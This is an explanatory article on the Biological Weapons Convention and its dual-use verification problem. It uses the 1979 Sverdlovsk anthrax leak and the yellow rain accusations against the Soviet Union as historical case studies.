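# Dual-use ambiguity and the unenforced Biological Weapons Convention

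## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and how a breach would be shown

Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), states give up biological and toxin weapons entirely. A biological weapon uses an agent such as a bacterium or a virus to cause disease in people, animals or crops. A toxin weapon uses a poison made by a living organism, such as the ricin in castor beans. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*, it supplemented the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited using such weapons but not making or storing them. In *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...* (2025), the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small secretariat in Geneva, counts 189 member states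 and describes the BWC as the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons.

The BWC has no inspectors, and a breach is hard to detect from outside. Much of what a weapons programme needs is dual-use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden purposes. The same organisms, equipment and knowledge are used in medicine, farming and defence against disease. Since 1975 governments have accused one another many times of breaking the treaty. Some accusations turned out to be right, and others have stayed unsettled for decades. Proposed international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because the chips and research that a forbidden AI project would use also serve ordinary ones.

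### The purpose test in Article I

Article I commits each state never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins if their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

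Under the rule that diplomats call the general purpose criterion, whether an agent is lawful depends on its type, its quantity and the state's purpose in holding it. No organism is banned outright, not even those that armies have put into weapons.

Anthrax is a disease of livestock that also kills people. The treaty allows a state institute to make a cattle vaccine by growing the bacterium that causes anthrax in a fermenter, a closed tank in which industry grows microorganisms. If the same staff grow the same bacterium in the same tank to fill bombs, their government has broken Article I. The tank itself falls under neither ban, since it is not an agent and nobody designed it to deliver one. A visitor who saw it running might not be able to tell whether the institute was making vaccine or weapons.

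Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, once had fermenters of this sort for producing anthrax, when no treaty forbade it. According to Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson toured the site in 1960 and asked his guide why the country did this. The guide replied that it was a lot cheaper than nuclear weapons. Outsiders judging another country's plant seldom get so frank an answer about its purpose. They are usually in the position of the US analysts who wrote a 1963 intelligence estimate, quoted by Leitenberg (1996) in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*. The analysts had found no Soviet factory for mass-producing biological agents and no evidence of a stockpile, but they added that research laboratories and existing vaccine plants "could provide these agents in quantity".

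A list of banned organisms would have been simpler to apply, but it would have caught laboratories working on cures and vaccines, which are often the ones that most need dangerous microbes. A list also goes out of date. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of non-governmental organisations founded in 2002, warned in its first yearbook that genetic engineering might yield new warfare agents built from only some components of an organism. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records that in August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on strengthening the treaty, pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so such a virus falls under the treaty as soon as it exists, with no amendment. Russia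 has tried and failed to replace the purpose test with lists and quantities.

Because of this flexibility, an accuser must prove intent to show a breach. Finding an agent, or the means to make it, is not enough. Cross, a former US intelligence official, and Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, state that possessing a capability does not indicate a breach, because capabilities are dual-use and increasingly common. A stock far larger than any vaccine programme could use helps the accuser's case, as does a munition, which is much harder to explain as medical. Beyond that, the accuser depends on orders, budgets and witnesses.

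Biodefence, the research meant to protect against biological attack, is the hardest case, and the BWC permits it. Scientists testing whether a vaccine would protect soldiers against a weapon have reason to work with the organism the weapon would carry, in a guarded military laboratory and often in secret. This looks to a rival like the early stage of a weapons programme. Article I bans development but does not mention research, so a dispute may depend on where research ended and development began. Even a former weapons plant can be legal, because Article II allows a state to divert its old programme to peaceful purposes instead of destroying it. The United States undertook to convert its facilities in this way when President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969.

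### Complaints, cooperation and declarations

A state that suspects another of a breach has two options under the treaty. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another, in pairs or all together, about any problem in applying the convention. It gives no one the right to enter a building or take a sample, and the accused state decides how much to show. Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and all parties must cooperate if it does.

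Two features of Article VI weaken it. A state making a complaint is supposed to submit all possible evidence with it, so it needs much of its proof before any investigation starts. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also all parties to the BWC, and any one of them can veto an inquiry into itself or an ally. Cuba used Article V in 1997, and Russia used both articles in 2022.

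BWPP's 2004 yearbook also describes ways to check compliance outside the treaty: investigations by the UN Secretary-General, inspections imposed on a single country, agreements between two or three governments, and monitoring by private groups. Most of the cases in which outsiders got furthest used these methods.

Article X obliges the parties to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology as fully as possible, while Article III forbids them to help anyone make weapons. The same shipment of laboratory equipment could fall under either article, depending on what the buyer does with it. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, observes that without a supporting institution each state decides for itself what Article X demands and when it has complied. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale, while importing countries want protection against refusals.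 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the issue was still among the most contested in the talks in August 2026. A state questioned for buying more equipment than its medicine seems to need can answer that Article X entitles it to the purchase.

The parties added a third instrument in 1986, when they agreed to exchange yearly declarations to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". These confidence-building measures originally covered four subjects. The parties widened them in 1991 and revised them in 2011, and they now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The subjects closely match the treaty's weak points, since lawful and unlawful work look most alike in vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories.

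The declarations have done less than they were designed to do, and nobody checks them. As of September 2025, the most reports filed in a single year was 113, about three for every five members. The public can read a state's report only if the state consents, according to *CBM Report Submissions*, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's portal for the reports. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also question whether the reports are complete and accurate, and find that few people analyse them. A state hiding a weapons programme can file a report that looks in order every April. The declarations can still help an accuser, because a state may later have to explain a laboratory it left out.

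### Why the treaty has no inspectors

The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors when diplomats negotiated the BWC. US officials judged that a demand for inspections would fail, and James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the outcome a "gentleman's agreement". Leitenberg dates the change in the Soviet position to the Stockholm Conference of 1986 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles of December 1987, more than a decade too late for the BWC.

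Leaving out verification also seemed to carry little risk. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and Cross and Klotz argue that most governments gave the weapons up easily because they saw little military use for them once nuclear weapons existed. British officials wanted separate treaties for biological and chemical weapons, with the biological one first. However, Sweden criticised the lack of verification during the negotiations, and France at first refused to join for that reason, according to *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2016; BTWC is another abbreviation for the treaty).

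The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, also rests on a purpose test, but it adds lists of particular chemicals, declarations that inspectors check on site, and a permanent organisation in The Hague to run the system. A member can also request an inspection of a suspected site in another member state, known as a challenge inspection. The BWC has a support unit of four people, who organise meetings and collect its members' declarations.

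### From suspicion to response

Catching a violator of the BWC takes four steps, and a case can stall at any of them, though arguments about the treaty often treat the process as a single act.

The first step in showing a breach is to detect an activity. Satellites, trade records and informants help outsiders learn that a laboratory exists, that a factory has grown or that people near a military site have fallen ill. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, counts open-source research and microbial forensics (tracing a microbe to its source) among the means that negotiators lacked in the 1990s.

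Showing that the activity is forbidden is a separate task, and the general purpose criterion makes it the hardest. The 1963 estimate did not get that far, because Soviet research was visible but its aim was unknown. The US State Department's compliance report for 2020 mostly did not either. According to Cross and Klotz, it raised concerns about China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but judged only North Korea to have an offensive weapons programme.

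Convincing other states of a breach depends on politics as well as evidence. A government may be certain because of a secret source but unable to say so without losing it. Other states may doubt its motives or prefer not to know. The parties have not settled what would count as enough evidence. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no agreed definition of verification under the BWC and describes its aim as building confidence in compliance. Revill sees a gap between what verification could now achieve technically and how member states regard it, and better instruments alone will not close that gap.

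The last step is usually called enforcement, meaning what other parties do once they believe a state has broken the agreement. Verification, the gathering and judging of evidence, can succeed completely even if no enforcement follows. The treaty offers little for enforcement beyond recourse to the Security Council and a promise in Article VII to help a state that a violation has put in danger.

South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and in 1981 began Project Coast, a secret programme that supplied agents to covert units for assassinating the regime's opponents. The programme had in effect ended by 1993, before American and British officials pressed the government about it. Proof came roughly a decade after the work began, when those officials interviewed the main figures and visited the facilities, and Nelson Mandela's government acknowledged the programme in documents it submitted under the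 BWC. All of this took place outside the treaty's complaint procedures. Cross and Klotz suggest that the American and British governments may have avoided those procedures because they would have had to show sensitive intelligence to too many states. They cite no document for this, but it fits with Article VI, which requires a complainant to put its evidence before the UN Security Council.

Anyone who wants to judge a disputed case therefore has five questions to answer:

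1. What did outsiders observe? A cluster of deaths, a building and a defector's story are very different starting points, and a later account of a case tends to blur what people knew at the time with what they learned afterwards.
2. Which lawful explanation fitted the observation? The accused state usually offers one, and under Article I it may well be true.
3. What evidence decided between the lawful explanation and the unlawful one? It may have been a quantity, a document, a witness or a confession, and in some cases nothing has decided the matter yet.
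4. How long did that take? A weapons programme can finish its work, or clear away the traces, while other governments are still arguing.
5. What followed? A government that has lost the argument over the facts may close its programme, move it elsewhere, or carry on and wait for the others to lose interest.

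## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979

In the spring of 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. The army ran a microbiology institute on a base called Compound 19 in the south of the city. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the US government believed that anthrax spores, the bacterium's hardy dormant form, had escaped from the institute into the air. Scientists did not settle how the disease had spread until 1994. The BWC had been in force for four years at the time of the outbreak, but their findings did not establish whether the Soviet Union had broken it.

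### Rumours and a diplomatic query

The first patients reached hospital on 4 April. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax a week later, and the city began sending most suspected cases to a single hospital. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that the authorities acted as though the disease might be coming from either airborne spores or food. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings, and officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The victims' families learned little. CBS News reported in 2001 that doctors told one man's relatives he had died of anthrax, but nobody told them how he had caught it.

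News of the outbreak reached the West through Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents for the National Security Archive. By October 1979 the CIA had heard rumours of 40 to 60 deaths but had too little evidence to attribute them to an illegal store of biological weapons agent. Early in 1980 *Possev*, an émigré magazine in Frankfurt, published a fuller account, describing an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. In March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Union probably had an illegal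 store of agents in Sverdlovsk, though it could not confirm weapons production there.

In mid-March 1980 the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry what had happened, the sort of consultation that Article V calls for. The ministry answered within days that anthrax had broken out among livestock and that people had caught the intestinal form by eating meat sold privately in violation of veterinary rules. By then White House officials had already leaked their suspicions to the press, and some observers thought the leak had ended any chance of a quiet settlement (Meselson 1988, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). The State Department also raised the matter at the treaty's first review conference, then meeting in Geneva (Guillemin 1999, *Anthrax*). Tass, the Soviet news agency, accused Washington of spurring on the arms race. On 28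 March the State Department asked for confidential talks between the two countries' medical and veterinary specialists. The Soviet government did not let its specialists discuss the outbreak with foreign colleagues until 1986.

### Why the meat explanation held up

Two Moscow physicians who had worked on the outbreak published a short article about it in a Soviet journal in May 1980, but did not say how many people had died. The full Soviet account came after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed state secrecy. Four doctors presented it to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson in Moscow in August 1986, and three Soviet medical officials repeated it to audiences in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1988.

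According to the Soviet doctors, a plant at Aramil, 15 km from the city, had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March 1979. Livestock in at least eight villages and settlements caught anthrax. Owners slaughtered sick animals without asking a vet and sold the meat privately, in a winter when meat was scarce. The doctors counted 96 human cases, 17 of the skin and 79 intestinal, and all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Nearly a third of the intestinal patients worked at a ceramics factory in the south of the city, which had put meat from an infected carcass on sale to its staff.

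Most of this account was hard to challenge from abroad. Anthrax had long affected livestock in the province, and a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968. Contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks in other countries, including one among hundreds of American pigs in 1952. Twenty-seven people had died of anthrax in the Russian city of Yaroslavl in 1927, probably from eating sausage. Doctors cannot reliably tell inhaled anthrax from swallowed anthrax by the symptoms, because the same toxin causes both. At the American meetings, one of the Soviet physicians showed colour autopsy photographs of a victim's intestines covered in lesions.

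The length of the epidemic also supported the contaminated-meat explanation. Specialists then believed that inhaled anthrax caused illness within two to six days, yet new patients kept arriving until the middle of May. A cloud that passed over the city on one day did not seem able to cause illness six weeks later, whereas infected meat could be stored in a refrigerator. To account for this, American analysts proposed two routes of infection, first through the air and then through cattle that the spores had contaminated.

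The American evidence was mostly secret, and some of it was wrong. A CIA memorandum of about 1980 claimed that the Soviet government had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, and treated this as a sign of an accident with a weapons agent. When Meselson and colleagues investigated in Sverdlovsk, they found that soldiers had taken little part, if any, in the medical response. The CIA had asked Meselson to review its material in 1980. He saw that much of it was second-hand reporting from Soviet doctors, and that it contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, although the analysts' theory required some cases. Donald Ellis, an American professor who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, told journalists that he had not noticed an outbreak. The same agencies were also accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson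 was helping to rebut, and Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened his doubts.

In 1988 Meselson judged the Soviet account "plausible and consistent with what is known about human and animal anthrax", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He also asked for more evidence, including the autopsy data, interviews with survivors and access to the military institute. Soviet officials had by then listed the institute in the yearly declarations that BWC members exchange, describing it as a laboratory that held no pathogens and studied how diseases of military importance spread. When asked what the institute was for, Pyotr Burgasov, the deputy health minister in 1979, referred the question to the Defence Ministry.

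US intelligence officers did not change their minds. In May 1988 the CIA subtitled its report on the lectures "The Deception Continues", and its analysts pointed to weaknesses in the Soviet account. Men, for instance, made up far more than half of the patients. The Soviet doctors attributed this to a custom of giving the head of the household the largest portion of meat, and to stomach trouble from drinking. There were almost no children among the patients, which the doctors thought was because children ate mainly inspected meat at school. Both explanations were possible, but the doctors had offered them after the fact and no outsider could check them. The account as a whole fitted all the evidence Western scientists could examine, but Soviet officials had chosen that evidence.

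### What the investigators found in 1992 and 1993

From 1990 journalists interviewed Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official account that food had caused the epidemic. In 1991 Andrei Mironyuk, a retired general of military intelligence, blamed an accidental release from a secret laboratory at the base, according to The Independent. Meselson, who had been asking to visit since 1983, obtained an invitation in 1992. His team spent two weeks there that June as guests of the city's university, and returned in August 1993. It included Guillemin, who ran the interviews; specialists in veterinary medicine and pathology; and Olga Yampolskaya, a Moscow doctor who had treated the victims in 1979 and taken part in the 1986 talks.

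Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The investigators therefore put together their own list of cases from what remained:

- a list of 68 dead, with addresses, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records in order to compensate the families;
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on that list, and with nine survivors or their relatives;
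- 66 grave markers in the part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims, 61 of them with names that were also on the list;
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies;
- hospital lists of about 110 patients whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax, and the full case histories of five survivors.

From these sources they tabulated 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They left out three people on the compensation list because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes. Later estimates are higher. *The sepsis model*, a medical review published in 2013, cites an analysis that suggested about 250 cases and 100 deaths. Judging by the graves, a toll near a thousand is very unlikely, though some people may have died elsewhere or without a diagnosis.

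The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax rather than swallowed it. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists who had helped perform them in 1979, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, re-examined preserved organs and tissue from 42 victims with Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that all 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, which drain the lungs. Only nine had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the gut, where swallowed anthrax would be expected to cause it. Thirty-nine of the 42 had intestinal lesions, but the pathologists attributed most or all of these to bacteria that had spread through the blood from the chest. The photographs from the 1988 lectures could therefore have been genuine and still have misled the audience. Meselson acknowledged that nobody had properly studied the pathology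 of intestinal anthrax for comparison.

To find the source of the airborne anthrax, the investigators asked where each victim had been during the day. Many victims lived elsewhere in the city, so a map of their homes alone would not have revealed the source. Five of the dead neither lived nor regularly worked near Compound 19, but relatives said they had attended classes for military reservists in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base next to it. One family still had a diary that gave the first day of classes as Monday 2 April. The reservists went home every evening, so if they were infected at Compound 32, it happened during the day and no earlier than that Monday.

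The team then mapped the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces it knew. It placed day workers at their jobs, reservists and people from the bases in their compounds, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. Of the 66, 57 fell inside a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked outside it. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs might have taken them into the strip. Eighteen of the patients worked at the ceramics factory, which lay in the strip.

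Farther south, anthrax also killed livestock in six villages, all along the continuation of the same line. In the most distant, Abramovo, 50 km from the base, a local commission recorded the loss of seven sheep and a cow. The first sheep died on 5 April. The date matters because the meat explanation only works if the animals fell ill before the people. The Soviet doctors had dated the first animal case to 29 March. The team found papers mentioning a slaughtered sheep on 28 March and another death on 3 April, but no record of a vet diagnosing anthrax in any animal before 5 April.

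Meselson and colleagues concluded from weather records and the location of cases that spores had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April. The human and animal cases lay along a line running from north-northwest to south-southeast. Observers at the city's airport recorded the wind every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival on 2 April and the first illness on 4 April, the wind blew along that line only on the Monday, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It did so in fewer than 2% of the observations for the rest of the month.

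Once the date of exposure was established, the late cases no longer counted as evidence against an airborne cloud of spores and instead showed how long the disease could take to appear. Among the fatal cases, the most common delay between exposure and illness was nine or ten days, and the longest was 43 days. Older experiments on monkeys had shown that spores could remain in the lungs for weeks, but this result had played little part in the debate during the 1980s. The team could not explain why none of the patients who had inhaled spores was under 24. It also held no interviews inside Compound 19, so it did not know where the people on the base had been that day.

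### Later work on timing and on the strain

Researchers still use the Sverdlovsk dates because so little other evidence exists on how inhaled anthrax develops in people. *Mechanistic within-host mathematical model of inhalational anthrax* (2025) simulated the infection inside the body and searched for the settings that best reproduced the dates on which 30 victims with autopsy-confirmed anthrax fell ill. The simulation assumes exposure on 2 April, so it gives no independent support to that date. A January 2026 review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, prefers 3 or 4 April and cites genetic studies, but the airport records show no wind along the line of cases on those days. A release on the night of 2 April would also fit poorly with the cases among reservists, who had gone home by evening.

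The tissue that the pathologists saved still contained the bacterium's DNA. In 2008, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* reported typing results consistent with claims that the army's strain came from a rodent caught in the Russian city of Kirov in the 1950s. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, recovered almost the whole genome by sequencing all the DNA in samples from two victims. The preservative had broken up the DNA and nearly all of it was human, so only about 1.2% of the sequence matched anthrax, but this covered 99% of a reference genome. Among 193 other anthrax genomes, the closest relatives were two strains used in vaccines. The genome looked like that of a natural strain from the region, with no trace of genetic engineering.

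The genome does little to settle the purpose of the work at Compound 19, because both a weapons factory and a vaccine laboratory can use a natural strain. The genome is more useful for future cases. Paul Keim, who led the project, told Infection Control Today that investigators could now recognise the strain if it turned up elsewhere and trace it to its origin.

### Whether the leak proved a breach

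By 1994 the evidence had shown that anthrax escaped from a military site. Under Article I, a state may keep anthrax at a military site to develop a vaccine, and officers at Compound 19 told Russian journalists that they had been doing this in 1979. A leak from lawful work would have been a lethal accident, shamefully covered up, but not a breach of the ban on weapons. Meselson and colleagues ended their article by stating that it remained to be learned "what activities were being conducted at the compound". *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, the *Moscow Times* report on the findings, cited an American diplomatic official who described the question of a formal violation as still open.

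Both sides therefore argued over how much anthrax had escaped, because the legality of holding it under Article I depends partly on the quantity. Vaccine tests need very little. An American military document of 1981 estimated that tens of kilograms must have escaped to kill so many people, and the DIA's published report of 1986 estimated up to 10 kg. Meselson and colleagues put the amount between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons programme, later said that he and other experts "hooted" at this estimate.

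Estimates of the amount released vary so widely because nobody can measure it directly. Meselson's team worked backwards from the share of workers who died in one workshop of the ceramics factory, using a model of how the wind would have thinned the cloud. The last step requires the probability that a person dies after inhaling a given dose, which no one has measured in humans. Two reasonable assumptions, both drawn from experiments on monkeys, gave estimates that differed by a factor of 150. Even the doses received by victims of the 2001 American letter attacks are unknown, according to *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* (2013). The high estimates are also questionable because American analysts made them when they suspected a much larger death toll, and 66 deaths would require a smaller release than a thousand.

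Agreement on the amount of anthrax released could have helped only those who doubted the vaccine explanation. A release of several kilograms would have ruled that explanation out, since no protective work needs anything close to that much. A small release would not have cleared the Soviet Union, because a building that holds a ton can still leak just a gram. Meselson's estimate is compatible with both defensive research and a brief accident at a weapons plant.

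Kanatjan Alibekov, who took the name Ken Alibek after he defected, had been a deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the Soviet weapons programme. He said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. In an interview for Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*, he said the accident happened because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He was probably repeating what colleagues had told him, since the army ran Compound 19 and he worked for the civilian arm. Foreign inspectors could not check his account because the Russian authorities never let them into the base.

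### Yeltsin's admission and the denials that followed

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right. He repeated this publicly on 27 May in an interview with the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". He added that Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had telephoned Ustinov and ordered the facilities closed, but that the army had moved the laboratories to another region and carried on. He said he had not spoken out earlier because nobody had asked him.

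*Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports that American intelligence analysts took Yeltsin's statement as final vindication. The statement has limits as evidence, because Yeltsin was repeating what the KGB had told him and published no documents. He also had reasons to speak, since Russian newspapers had been asking what he had known. But he was accusing his own armed forces and contradicting the position of the state he now led in part, which people seldom do without grounds. He also spoke of weapons, while the epidemiologists could speak only of a release. In September 1992 his deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, went further, telling reporters that the Soviet Union had broken the convention with an offensive programme that ran until March of that year (Los Angeles Times, 1992). He gave no details, and his reported remarks concerned the programme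 as a whole, not the outbreak.

Other Russian officials disagreed almost at once. That same month Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general who chaired Yeltsin's committee on chemical and biological disarmament, doubted in print that the infection had come from the base. He promised that his committee would investigate, but its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published theirs. Valentin Yevstigneyev, the general in charge of biological defence, shared Kuntsevich's doubts and said that work at the base in 1979 had included an anthrax vaccine. The Russian government later returned to blaming food for the outbreak.

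In 1998 Yevstigneyev gave a newspaper the longest version of the denial. Most of his points do not survive comparison with the evidence:

| Yevstigneyev's objection in 1998 | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Nobody on the base fell ill | The compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19 |
| A single release would have run its course in two or three days | Illness began up to six weeks after exposure |
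| People fell ill 50 km away | The cases at that distance were sheep and a cow, downwind of the base |
| Experts found four strains, which no single bomb would contain | Sahl and colleagues found no mixture in two victims, though other victims' tissue might differ |

The four strains would in any case have damaged the official Soviet story more than the American one, because in 1988 the Soviet doctors had maintained that the bacteria from patients, meat, animals and bone meal all belonged to the same strain. Instead of relying on the meat explanation, Yevstigneyev said he had compared three explanations by computer and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute had scored highest. He conceded that a workshop there had once built copies of small American bombs for tests on an island in the Aral Sea, but he called this work defensive and said it took place well before the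 epidemic. He said that in 1979 the institute held only a few ampoules of anthrax, for testing vaccines.

### What other governments did

The Carter administration made its suspicion public within weeks of finding the evidence persuasive, but neither it nor any other government did much more. In August 1980 the United States asked Britain for confidential consultations about the case, and Britain agreed. American diplomats had also considered the possibility that the Soviet government would ask the World Health Organization to investigate. They expected the Soviet government to try to set the terms and keep foreign specialists out of Sverdlovsk. A 15-page legal memorandum added to State Department files in about 1982 discussed what would count as a violation and how to bring a formal charge. No government complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry.

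The Reagan administration instead repeated the accusation every year, with Sverdlovsk as its main ground for claiming that Moscow was violating the treaty. Some allied governments and independent American experts thought the evidence thin. American officials could not easily answer them because, as Meselson complained in 1988, both the evidence and the government's evaluation of it were largely classified. Internal papers published by the journalist David Hoffman (2010) show senior Soviet officials debating how to maintain the cover-up in the face of American and British protests. But the programme continued throughout the thirteen years between the outbreak and Yeltsin's admission.

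Yeltsin promised in April 1992 that Russia would comply with the convention, and signed a law granting better pensions to the families of the dead. Wampler and Blanton found in 2001 that the families had apparently never received the increase. The institute in Yekaterinburg remained under military control. In August 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to it, citing its links to a Russian biological weapons programme.

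## The yellow rain accusations

While the anthrax dispute was still open, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC in a second way. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told journalists in West Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said physical evidence from Southeast Asia contained abnormally high levels of three mycotoxins, which are poisons that moulds make. Refugees from Laos described a yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs and dried into sticky spots. In 1979 the *Baltimore Sun* had quoted a Hmong soldier who called it "yellow rain".

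Tucker (2001) wrote in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* that, if the charge was true, armies were using toxins in war for the first time. Unlike at Sverdlovsk, the purpose would have been obvious, because a vaccine programme could not explain spraying toxins on villages. Governments and scientists argued instead about whether the attacks had happened.

### From the refugee camps to Berlin

From 1960, the CIA recruited the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, to fight communist forces. After the communists took power in 1975, Lao and Vietnamese troops attacked those who kept resisting, and tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. Some told relief workers that aircraft had dropped poison on their villages. Khmer Rouge soldiers, whom Vietnam had driven from power in Cambodia, made similar claims. Haig's March 1982 report to Congress and a second that November from his successor,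 George Shultz, listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and June 1982. American officials put the death toll at more than 6,500 in Laos and nearly 1,000 in Cambodia.

The Carter administration had protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979 without naming a poison. The reported symptoms, especially heavy bleeding, fitted no known chemical weapon, and the US Army's chemical laboratory in Maryland found none in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins that had killed thousands of Soviet peasants who ate mouldy grain in 1944. Her agency sent a leaf and stem from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He reported three trichothecenes, in a combination and at concentrations that he said did not occur naturally in the region.

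Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified documents to trace that sample. A Thai army officer had given it to the US embassy in March 1981. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, though they had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients there blamed malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue.

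At the end of August the State Department asked Watson's agency to prepare to publish the result. She and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", because no other laboratory had confirmed the result. Richard Burt, the official handling the matter, advised Haig to keep the news from the press for the moment "in order not to preempt our strategy for securing the maximum impact". When Haig spoke in Berlin ten days later, his physical evidence was one analysis of one sample.

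American intelligence agencies set out the full case in February 1982. They conceded that their evidence on the Soviet role was not scientific proof but called it "thoroughly convincing", because testimony, samples, defectors and secret intelligence all supported the same conclusion. These sources were less independent than they seemed, because the refugees' accounts had led officials to the yellow material and suggested which toxins to test for, and officials then used the laboratory results as evidence that the refugees were credible.

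### The refugees' testimony

A State Department officer and a consular official interviewed 22 Hmong in June 1979, and four Army medical specialists interviewed 38 more that October. The Army team wanted eyewitnesses, so its Hmong interpreters selected people who said they had seen an attack, and neighbours who remembered none were not interviewed. The questionnaire began with questions about the person's health before "this incident" and where they had been when it happened, which assumed an attack had taken place. Former officers of the Hmong army ran the two camps that produced nearly all the accounts. Tucker adds that many refugees hoped cooperation would win them asylum in the West, which gave them a reason to say what the interviewers seemed to want to hear.

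Haig's report matched the refugees' symptoms to trichothecene poisoning. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who later ran the Sverdlovsk interviews, examined the records of 217 interviews from 1979 to 1983 and found a much weaker match. About 8% of the interviewees mentioned bloody vomiting, 10% bloody diarrhoea and 21% rashes or blisters. Only five described all the symptoms in the report. Nobody preparing the report had compared the symptoms with the effects of local diseases, smoke or bomb blasts.

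In November 1983, after repeated requests from the embassy in Bangkok, the State and Defense Departments sent a full-time team to check the accounts of attacks. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) describes the team's work using telegrams that the government later declassified. Meselson and Robinson were leading critics of the accusations, but the telegrams came from the government's own investigators. One man had said he saw attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have done so while fighting in a distant jungle, he said others had told him. When speaking in front of a group, another man described gas attacks, but he denied them when the interviewer took him outside alone. A resistance commander who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where officials said most of the attacks in Laos took place, said he had never experienced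 one.

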